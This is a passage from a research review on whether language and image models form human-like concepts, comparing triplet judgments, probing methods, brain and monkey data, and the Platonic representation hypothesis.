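| Model | Trained on images? | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
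| Gemini 1.0 Pro | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weakness on movement may arise because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because movement is harder to learn without a body. How researchers phrase the question also affects the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's. It was 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm, but 0.88 when the researchers used ratings of how easily people can grasp things.

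Even a perfect score would not refute all of the grounded view, because the questions measure how strongly people experience a flower by smell, not what it smells like. A model can learn from text that people smell flowers without representing the scent itself.

### Did images make GPT-4 more human-like?

Xu, Peng and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to its training on images. If they are right, GPT-4 should have improved most on properties related to sight. To test this, they measured how closely people's ratings of each property followed their ratings of visual experience. This correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. They then calculated how much the match with people had improved on each property,

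improvement = z(r for GPT-4) − z(r for GPT-3.5), with z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The z formula stretches the scale near 1, where further gains are harder. Imageability improved by 1.26 on this scale and valence by only 0.19. Across the 18 properties, how strongly a property was linked to sight explained 70% of the variance in improvement. The pattern weakened or disappeared when the researchers used a non-visual property as the reference point instead of sight.

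This is suggestive, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training text and later tuning, and OpenAI has published few details. GPT-4 also had more room to improve on properties where GPT-3.5 did badly. GPT-3.5 scored 0.26 on imageability but 0.71 on concreteness, which seems odd because people's ratings of the two are closely related. It may have misunderstood the question about imageability, in which case GPT-4's gain need not have come from training on images.

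Other results in the study also count against the explanation. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell short on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. This gain was larger than the one on sight, even though pictures show little about taste, but the two are only roughly comparable because the spread of ratings differs between properties. Among Google's models, the link to sight explained only 26% of the variance in improvement from PaLM 2 to Gemini. Although Gemini had learned from images and GPT-3.5 had not, Gemini matched people's ratings of visual experience less well.

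The final version also reports that DeepSeek-V3 performs about as well as GPT-4. The researchers cite this as further evidence that language models struggle with concepts related to the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may come more from general progress than from training on images.

### What a text-only model gets right about pictures

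Similarity judgments test more than ratings of single properties do, because a model has to combine many properties of each thing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues took vectors from Llama 3 70B as it matched descriptions to words, and used them to predict several kinds of human judgment. On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity, the correlation with the ratings was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText.

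The vectors also capture differences within a category. In one test, researchers used them to predict people's ratings for 52 combinations of category and property, such as the speed of different animals. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. Only a few predictions failed, and the worst was for how old the wearers of different clothes tend to be. Text therefore conveys many physical facts, including some that people usually learn by looking.

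The THINGS triplets are a harder test, because the human participants saw photographs. The vectors scored 52.4%, which is 56% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. The best CLIP model scored about the same before probing, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored only 46.7%. So a model trained without images predicted people's choices about photographs as well as some good image models did. This is strong evidence that language carries much of the structure of everyday concepts.

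The vectors did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the human THINGS embedding from the vectors, the reconstruction was least accurate for colour, followed by texture and shape.

Brain recordings gave a matching result. The model's vectors predicted brain activity in people looking at THINGS pictures, especially in areas that respond to particular categories such as faces or places. But in the early visual areas, the embedding fitted to human choices explained activity that the vectors did not. The vectors therefore seem to lack information about how things look rather than what they are.

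The study provides less evidence about whether a larger model would fill these gaps. Models that were larger or had more training data tended to arrange concepts more like Llama 3 70B, but the researchers did not report whether errors on colour decrease as models get larger.

### A text-only model beside one that sees

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to a text-only model and a multimodal one. GPT-3.5 received the names and definitions of the three objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received their photographs. Each model made 4.7 million choices, as many as the human dataset contains. Both models date from 2023, although the final paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

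The researchers fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each model's choices, using the same method as for people. They could give most of the dimensions a simple name, such as "animal-related". They then checked how many of each model's dimensions had a correlation above 0.4 with a human one:

| | GPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini Pro Vision (pictures) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
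| Objects sorted into the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The last row shows how many dimensions are needed to explain 95% to 99% of what the full embedding predicts about choices. The models' choices depended on fewer properties at a time than people's did. Both models also drew finer distinctions of meaning. For example, GPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. The text-only model was better at sorting objects into categories than the model that saw pictures.

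Gemini had more dimensions for shape and arrangement, such as "round" and "many small things", but none for particular colours. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* lists 66 human dimensions, which include white, red, black and orange. Gemini could see the colours but rarely based its choices on them. Du and colleagues think that prompts could draw a model's attention to properties such as "red". If so, some of the difference between models and humans lies in what models treat as relevant rather than in what they can represent.

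Gemini's embedding also matched brain activity better than GPT-3.5's. Du and colleagues used RSA to compare each embedding with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. GPT-3.5's embedding matched the scans about 60% as well as the human embedding did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. With a regression, which can reweight the dimensions, GPT-3.5's rose to about 90% and Gemini's almost equalled the human embedding. GPT-3.5's embedding therefore contained most of the relevant information but weighted it differently.

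This study can't show that training on images caused the gap between Gemini and GPT-3.5, because Gemini was also shown the photographs during the test. GPT-3.5 judged "flower" in general, while Gemini and the human participants judged one particular flower. Du and colleagues report that a language model agrees with people more when it reads a description of the picture, including details such as colour, so part of the gap comes from what the models were shown.

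Newer models that accept images have come close to human perception on some tests but not on others. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) built maps of natural objects from models' similarity judgments, and the maps' main axes corresponded strongly to those of human perception. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, however, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 47% of triplets of materials, where chance is 33%. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing the lengths of lines.

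### Comparing models with and without image training

A better test is to take a text-only model, train a copy of it on pictures as well, and then question both using only text. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared such pairs on questions that required knowing how categories fit together, for example that a cat is an animal. The models trained on pictures often answered better. But when the researchers examined the category knowledge itself, through both the models' answers and their internal vectors, they found no significant difference. The models trained on pictures were better at using the same knowledge, much as larger language models seem to be better at using similar concepts.

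Text already conveys categories well, so this result doesn't show whether pictures would improve a model's concepts of colour or texture. *The Grounding Gap* describes an earlier comparison, from 2021, which found that training on pictures made models more human-like on concrete words but helped little on abstract ones.

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models on THINGS concepts and found no benefit from image training. On its own, image training made no significant difference to how well a model's map of the concepts matched people's (t = 0.34). In the regression with all the other properties, it predicted a worse match (lower R², β = −0.102). The human map came from choices about photographs, so a model that had learned about appearance should have had an advantage.

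The negative estimate is weak evidence of harm, though. It is barely significant, with a standard error of 0.052, and the researchers warn that their collection contained few multimodal models. Google's Gemma 3 27B was trained on images and text, and its Gemma 2 27B on text alone. Before instruction tuning, Gemma 3 scored far lower than Gemma 2, but afterward they scored about the same. Low scores from a few untuned models, which may not have followed the question, could have produced much of the apparent harm.

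What a language model learns from text can even help make an image model more human-like. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared image networks that had the same architecture, training pictures and random starting weights. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's vectors. The networks trained on the vectors better matched people's judgments of how similar scenes are.

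None of these experiments fully tests grounded cognition. Trott points out in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that most vision-language models passively link pictures with text. They don't explore their surroundings or handle things, and they lack the other senses. Even if image training adds little, bodily experience might still add a lot.

### Abstract concepts and the effect of size

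People connect words with experience even when the words name things nobody can see or touch, such as justice, so abstract words may favour text-only models less than they seem to. Someone who thinks of art may recall a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. *The Grounding Gap* tested whether language models make similar connections, and found that the answer depends heavily on how one asks them.

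In one experiment, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. For each kind, they calculated its share of the answers to each word, correlated the models' shares with people's, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached 0.37, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.97 for people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model reached 0.33, compared with a ceiling of 0.91.

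The models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 stated properties, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, not far below the human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models clearly matched people better on this task, but not when listing properties. The researchers also examined two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. For most of the properties, they found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. These properties included sensory ones, on which the models' own answers were still far from the human ceiling.

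Models therefore have much of this information but don't mention it the way people do. The researchers doubt that more scale and text will change this, but their experiments don't rule out a simpler cause. Instruction tuning teaches models a style of answering, and a model that favors dictionary-like answers would list few feelings, whatever its concepts are like. Training on pictures doesn't seem to close the gap, since GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all accept images and still show it.

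The difference between rating and listing may also explain why language models seem good at emotion in some studies and bad in others. Text contains many clues to whether a word is positive or negative, and even GPT-3.5 rated this almost exactly as people do. But the models fall far short of people when asked to list the feelings a word brings to mind.

The evidence so far favours the view that language carries most of the structure of everyday concepts, including their categories and many physical properties. Text-only models fall furthest short on colour, texture and movement. Larger ones give better explicit ratings, even of some sensory properties, which suggests that text contains more about the senses than the smaller models learned. But no study here shows that increasing a text-only model's size makes it weigh colour and texture as people do when judging similarity, and adding pictures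 has so far closed only part of that gap.

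## How much does the answer depend on the measure and the dataset?

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the effect of model size by testing the same networks in different ways. In their work on the Levels triplets, Muttenthaler and colleagues also used THINGS to compare a small, a base and a large vision transformer, all trained only on ImageNet.

| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | Small | Base | Large |
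|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vectors | 39.3% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| After a linear transformation | 50.0% | 45.5% | 44.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 59.4% | 60.5% | 60.8% |

The smallest network is the most human-like in the first two rows and the least human-like in the last. For the last row, the researchers fitted SigLIP to human choices, used it to label ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, and trained each transformer to reproduce those labels. A linear transformation only reweights and mixes a network's final vectors, while this fine-tuning can change every layer. The large network could therefore learn a human-like arrangement at least as well as the small one, although ordinary training hadn't given it one. Three networks with one training recipe can't establish a general rule about size, but they show how much the ranking depends on the method.

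### What fitting hides

A linear probe shows whether a model's vectors contain the information people use. It is less useful for deciding which of several models is most like people, as *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* showed with simulated participants. For each of 20 image networks, the researchers fitted a linear transformation of the network's vectors to about 4.5 million THINGS choices. They then used each fitted network to simulate a participant, adding enough randomness to make its choices as unpredictable as real ones. They fitted all 20 original networks to these simulated choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices about new pictures. If probing identified the right model, the best predictor would be the network that had produced the choices.

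They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data:

| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the right network won |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | under 20% |
| About 100,000 | under 50% |
| 4.2 million | under 80% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often came out as the best match when another network had produced the choices. Adding ten more networks lowered the best rate to about 70%. Even the broad type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) could be identified only 73.7% of the time. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help, so wider vectors were not the main problem, unlike in the brain studies.

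Fitting makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose people give "is an animal" twice as much weight as colour. Network A's weights for the two properties are 3 and 1, and network B's are 1 and 3. Fitting multiplies A's entries by 2/3 and 1, and B's by 2 and 1/3, so both networks end up with weights of 2 and 1. They now make identical choices, although A was much closer to people before fitting.

All 20 real networks moved towards VICE, the embedding fitted to human choices, but they didn't become identical because each lacks some of the relevant information. The networks that began furthest from VICE moved a long way, and they were often the ones that the simulations failed to identify.

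In the original THINGS comparison, each probe learned from about 433,000 triplets and the leading models finished within 1.5 points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which is closest to people. If scores after probing don't rise with network size, larger networks may be no more human-like than smaller ones, or the probe may have removed a difference that existed before. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify in the simulations, but it also predicted real human choices less well. Reporting scores before and after probing at least shows how much of a result depends on the fit.

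Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured how much flexible fitting can inflate a score. They generated pairs of artificial representations with a known correlation, aligned each pair in several ways, and tested the alignment on new points:

| True correlation | Rotation only | Rotation, then stretching each dimension | Any linear map |
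|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.50 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.90 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |

Aligning two representations with a rotation recovers the true strength of their match almost exactly. A free linear map overstates a weak match by about half and a strong one by less than 1%, probably because it can shrink the dimensions that the two representations don't share. This uneven error can distort a trend in either direction. An improvement from 0.50 to 0.90 looks a fifth smaller than it is, while one from 0.10 to 0.50 looks slightly larger.

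These figures come from artificial data and a comparison between two models, so the inflation in studies of people could be larger or smaller. Procrustes R², which Studdiford and colleagues used for language models, should have less of this problem than a linear probe, because the only stretching it allows is one overall change of scale, which made no difference in the simulation.

### Broad and fine distinctions

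The choice of test items matters as much as the fit. Most THINGS triplets are random, so they rarely test distinctions within a category. If the database had 20 equally large categories, about 86% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories, and 14% would contain exactly two from the same category. Only one in 400 would contain three from the same category, such as three animals. A model could therefore score well on THINGS without matching people's judgments about which animals are alike.

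The Levels dataset tests broad differences (coarse triplets) and category boundaries separately, and it also has fine triplets, which show three pictures from one category. The three ImageNet transformers, with their vectors unmodified, agreed with the majority of people on these shares of triplets:

| | Small | Base | Large | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 40.1% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
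| Fine | 51.3% | 46.0% | 40.8% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 92.2% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The largest network looked the most human-like when tested on category boundaries, but on fine distinctions it scored more than ten points below the smallest. This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet accuracy predicts success on triplets whose correct answer depends on category, but hardly predicts agreement with people on the THINGS dataset.

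More training data can also look helpful or harmful depending on the test items. DINO was trained on ImageNet, and its successor, DINOv2, was trained on a larger set of images. DINOv2 did better on coarse triplets (57.4% against 52.4%) but worse on fine ones (57.7% against 62.9%), so a study that used only one kind of triplet would have found one model clearly better. The training methods also differ, so the data may not be the cause.

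*Cat, Rat, Meow* includes other word triplets, besides the "meow" example, in which one word can be matched by association or by type. People paired a dryer with lint and a surfboard with a pier, while untuned language models paired the dryer with a dishwasher and the surfboard with a toothbrush. A test with many such items would make all these models look less human-like. The researchers caution that these triplets are only examples and that a larger test is needed to show how common the pattern is.

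### Do different tasks reveal the same concepts?

If a person's concepts are stable, different ways of asking about them should give similar results. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, checked this for 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, using three tasks:

- **Features.** Dutch-speaking Belgians listed properties of each thing, and four raters then judged which properties applied to which things.
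- **Triplets.** Eighteen Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- **Ratings.** Ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of the 30 concepts and compared the maps using a squared Procrustes correlation, which measures the share of variation in one map explained by another. The human maps matched closely despite the differences in task, language and country. The squared correlation was 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings.

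GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, did the same three tasks. Its resemblance to people depended heavily on which task produced its map:

| GPT-3's map from | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's rating map also explained less than half of the variation in its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a common core of concepts for all their answers, and that a language model may have no such core because it derives each word's meaning from the surrounding text.

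The results support a narrower conclusion, that most of GPT-3's inconsistency comes from the ratings. Its feature and triplet maps agreed at 0.72, the same as the least similar pair of human maps. GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human ratings were also averaged over ten people, which removes noise that a single model's answers may retain. Because the dataset included only tools and reptiles, a map can score well mainly by separating the two groups.

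Evidence on later models is indirect and mixed. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's representations of concepts to predict word similarity, THINGS choices and ratings of specific properties, which suggests that the model does have a common core. But newer models' answers also depend on the task. In *The Grounding Gap*, models from 2026 rated the properties of abstract words much as people did, but listed very different properties from people when asked to come up with their own. A newer model may therefore have stable concepts even if its answers on different tasks imply different ones.

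Differences in task difficulty can distort the measured effect of model size. If small models can do triplet tasks but can't use rating scales, a study that uses ratings will find a larger benefit of size than one that uses triplets, even if the models' concepts are the same.

### How context changes the right answer

The third picture in a THINGS triplet can change how people compare the other two, as the tomato example showed. But a model with fixed vectors gives a cat and a dog the same similarity score whether the third picture shows a wolf or a candelabra.

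Born and colleagues studied a more explicit kind of context, a separate picture shown along with the others. They used data from an experiment in which people saw one picture surrounded by eight more and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers formed a triplet from the two chosen pictures and one that the person had not chosen, which they treated as the odd one out. The central picture was the context.

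They then let the context change how similarity works:

s = xᵢᵀAxⱼ.

This is a dot product in which a table A, computed from the context picture, weights each property. Suppose the vectors record whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle, so that a dog is (1, 0), a canoe is (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart is (1, 1). With equal weights, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight on animals, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. A picture of a ship could instead double the weight on vehicles, which would make the dog the odd one out. Without weights that change with context, a fixed set of vectors would give the same answer in both cases.

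| Share of choices predicted | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vectors | 53.6% | 47.1% |
| Fitted, without context | 59.0% | 58.2% |
| Fitted, with context | 65.7% | 68.2% |

DINOv2 starts well ahead of SigLIP. Fitting alone closes most of the gap, and SigLIP overtakes DINOv2 once the model also takes context into account. The data may favour the context model, because people compared the three pictures in each triplet only with the central picture, never with each other. All the networks were the base size, so we can't tell from this study whether larger ones would gain more from context.

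### Scoring how two observers decide

Two observers can be equally accurate and still find different pictures difficult. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) developed a score that captures this without depending on either observer's accuracy.

To compare a network with a monkey on cars and chairs, researchers first find the direction in the network's vectors that best separates the two categories. Each picture's position along that direction is its decision variable. A typical car lies far from the boundary between the categories, and a car that looks a little like a chair lies near it. The researchers do the same with the activity of the monkey's neurons, then correlate the two sets of positions. They calculate the correlation within each category, so merely telling cars from chairs does not raise the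 score. A high score means that the cars nearest the boundary for the network also tend to be nearest it for the monkey.

Noise would lower this correlation, so they split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculate

corrected correlation = (agreement between observers) / (agreement between each observer's own halves).

The recordings came from two monkeys that saw 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The two monkeys' decision variables had a correlation of 0.57. Across 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower correlations (r = −0.70). The same pattern appeared in recordings from another monkey (r = −0.84). Networks trained on larger datasets, including CLIP, averaged 0.24.

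Error consistency had given a more favourable picture of large datasets in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues. Qian and colleagues give two reasons why that measure can mislead. First, the limit that unequal accuracies put on κ can be severe. If they differ by d, then

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

A network 40 percentage points less accurate than people can reach an error consistency with them of at most 0.31, while one 10 points less accurate can reach 0.80. A network could therefore seem to become more human-like just by becoming more accurate. Biases towards particular answers also affect error consistency. The earlier studies got a network's answer by combining its probabilities for many ImageNet categories, which biased networks towards the same few answers on edge drawings. When Qian and colleagues trained a classifier on the networks' vectors instead, the networks' answers agreed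 with each other much less.

On the monkey recordings, however, the measures mostly agree. Networks with higher decision variable correlations also had higher error consistency with the monkeys, and category-level RSA showed the same decline in similarity as ImageNet accuracy rose. The conflict with the 2021 study is therefore probably due more to differences in the pictures, the observers and how answers were read out than to the new formula.

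The result may not apply to people, since these objects mean little to a monkey. Simple visual properties may also explain part of the result. Raw pixels had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, more than half the networks' average. If more accurate networks discard more of this pixel-level information, their scores could be lower even if their concepts are no less monkey-like.

### Which models are in the sample

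Qian and colleagues also found that networks from the same family resemble each other far more than networks from different families do. Their 43 networks come from 15 families, but all 14 networks with an accuracy above 82% come from four families. So the evidence for the decline comes from fewer independent cases than it seems, and something else those four families share could explain it.

Differences between families can also hide an effect of size. Here is an invented example with two families of models:

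| Family | Parameters | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 50% |
| A | 100 million | 53% |
| A | 1 billion | 56% |
| B | 1 billion | 46% |
| B | 10 billion | 49% |
| B | 100 billion | 52% |

Within each family, every tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by three points. But family B has larger models and a less helpful training method, which lowers accuracy by ten points at the same size. Across all six models, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of size is exactly zero. If B had the better training method instead, this correlation would exaggerate the benefit of size.

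The CLIP ResNets may be a real case of this. Their probed scores rose slightly with size, while size had almost no effect across all the networks tested on THINGS.

A regression can separate the two by giving each family its own starting level:

accuracy = a + u(family) + β × log₁₀(parameters) + error.

In the example, β is 3 with the family term and 0 without it. A random-effects model treats the values of u as draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose width the regression estimates. This lets families with only one or two models contribute, and stops the regression from treating ten versions of one model as ten independent observations. Letting β vary between families as well shows whether size helps some families more than others.

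Random effects require a family's starting level to be unrelated to the size of its models, which is false in the example. Adding each family's average size as a separate term corrects for this, but estimating that term takes many more than two families. If the larger models in a family also trained on more data, β will include the effect of the extra data.

### The measures compared

The last column gives the usual direction of the results, with size and capability kept apart where the studies allow it.

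| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it ignores | Results on scale and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, zero-shot | The model's vectors | Everything except which pair is closest | Flat for most image models, falling in some families; flat for language models' vectors |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, probed | The information in the vectors | How prominent that information was | Flat or slightly rising with size; higher with large, varied datasets |
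| RSA | The model's vectors | With ranks, how large the differences in similarity are | Mixed for human judgments; falling with ImageNet accuracy for monkey neurons |
| Procrustes R² | Relative distances in the model's map | The map's orientation, overall size and location | Rising with language benchmarks; little separate effect of parameter count |
| Error consistency | Agreement expected from the two accuracies | Which wrong answer each observer gave | Often rising up to human accuracy, with no clear trend beyond it; little effect of size |
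| Decision variable correlation | The pair of categories to separate | Accuracy, bias and anything irrelevant to separating them | Falling with ImageNet accuracy, in monkeys |
| Regression on brain activity | The information in the vectors | How prominent that information was | Levelling off for image models; rising for language models, partly because of wider vectors |

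## If capable models agree with each other, do they also agree with people?

Researchers can also compare models with one another, which takes no human participants. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that models become more alike as they become more capable because they are all approaching the same representation of reality. Capable models should end up with human-like concepts if people's concepts are also close to that representation, but that condition is a separate assumption. López-Cardona and colleagues state it explicitly when they apply the hypothesis to the brain. They reason that larger models should match brain activity better if models converge and brains share the representation they converge on.

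### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, a photograph of a sleeping cat and the words "a cat asleep on a sofa" are two shadows of the same event. Huh and colleagues propose that a network that learns from enough data of any kind recovers a statistical model of the events that produced the data.

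To test this, they needed to compare image models with language models, whose vectors have different lengths and unrelated entries. They used captioned pictures and looked at neighbours. For each picture i, they listed the k pictures that the image model places closest to it. They then listed the k captions that the language model places closest to the caption of i, and calculated

overlap(i) = (number of items on both lists) / k.

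If k is 10 and the two lists for a cat picture have two items in common, the overlap is 0.2. The score for two models is the average overlap across all items.

Among 78 image models, those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker ones differed more from each other. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image models, and better image models also shared more with language models. CLIP models had the highest overlap with language models, as expected, since they learned from captions.

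The overlap never exceeded 0.16, though, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. That is still above chance, since unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably comes from what captions leave out, because more detailed captions raised the overlap.

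In one of their examples, the distances between colours in some language models resemble the distances that people perceive. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur near each other in photographs. For colour, at least, text, photographs and human perception can lead to similar structures.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

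- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only separates cats from candelabras can rely on fur, colour or outline. A network that also has to name breeds and describe what the cats are doing has fewer options.
- **Large capacity.** If an objective has a best representation, a large network is more likely to get close to it. Two small networks may settle on different approximations.
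- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency gets stronger with size.

They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. For some kinds of contrastive training, the best possible similarity between two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

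s(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and words both record every event without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both, so the similarities are too. Real pictures and words do lose information. A photograph can't express a belief in free speech, and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one.

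Only the first reason extends naturally to people, who also have to do many things with what they see. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from the world, but also warn that developers often try to make models imitate human reasoning. This could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

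Later theory also suggests that scale is a slow way to make models agree, and that the training objective matters more. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from another. It proves that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. Next-word prediction, which uses pairs from within a single document, needed 42 times as many training samples on the same text to reach the same agreement with image models. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the better pairs, agreed more closely with the image vectors of DINOv2 and CLIP than any language model tested did, including some with 72 billion parameters.

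### Correcting for width and depth

Larger models can score higher on measures of convergence without having learned anything more in common, a problem that also affects brain studies. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes.

Wider vectors can raise a similarity score by chance. If two networks give unrelated random vectors to the same n pictures, some entries will still correlate across the two networks by accident, and wider vectors have more entries that can match. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares all pairwise similarities much as RSA does, adds up these accidental matches, so its chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, this ratio was as high as 8. The chance score for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which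 doesn't depend on width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 pairs of layers, while comparing a 24-layer model with a 40-layer one gives 960. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, so that the picture of a cat might go with the caption for a canoe. They recalculate the score, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat this many times. The result is a range of scores that the same two models would get if their representations had nothing to do with each other. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

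s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large ones score 0.55 with a threshold of 0.44. The raw score rises by 0.15, but the calibrated score is 0.20 for both pairs.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and measured how closely each score followed the language model's capability:

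| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the global trend disappears. More capable models still agree more about which items are neighbours, but they don't agree more about how far away those neighbours are. Video models gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, the original researchers received the work positively.

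Their main result, which used neighbour overlap, still holds after the correction, but the correction shows that it supports less than the hypothesis claims. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures of agreement from weak to strong and places neighbour overlap near the weak end, whereas the hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement. Even the weaker version is disputed. Shang and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which the agreement dropped substantially in larger-scale tests.

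Shang and colleagues think models mainly share the directions between concepts. After rotating one model's vectors to fit another's, they compared the steps between many pairs of concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", in both models. Between language models, these steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, while the positions of the concepts had only 0.36. Between image and language models, the figures were 0.49 and 0.25. For untrained networks, the similarity of the steps was near zero, so the agreement comes from training.

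### Broad agreement and local disagreement

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models and found much stronger agreement on the broad arrangement of sentences than within small neighbourhoods. This seems at first to contradict Gröger and colleagues.

Their method is a version of RSA that can leave out distant pairs. It keeps a pair of sentences only if one is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. As k grows, more pairs enter the correlation, until it becomes ordinary RSA. For sentences from the web, the results were approximately:

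| Neighbourhood size, as a share of all sentences | Correlation between models |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| All sentences | 0.53 |

Wu and Khosla measure how much models agree at each level of detail, while Gröger and colleagues measure how agreement changes with capability. For example, two weak models might have a correlation of 0.53 overall and 0.05 among near neighbours, while two strong models have 0.53 and 0.10. Broad agreement is then much higher than local agreement in both pairs, but only local agreement improves with capability. The two studies also define local agreement differently. Two models can agree on a sentence's ten nearest neighbours but rank them differently, which would give a high overlap and a low correlation.

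Some of the drop to 0.10 may come from the method. Distances between near neighbours vary less than distances between all sentences, so the same noise lowers their correlation more. Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that the correlation can also be higher in small neighbourhoods, so a drop isn't inevitable.

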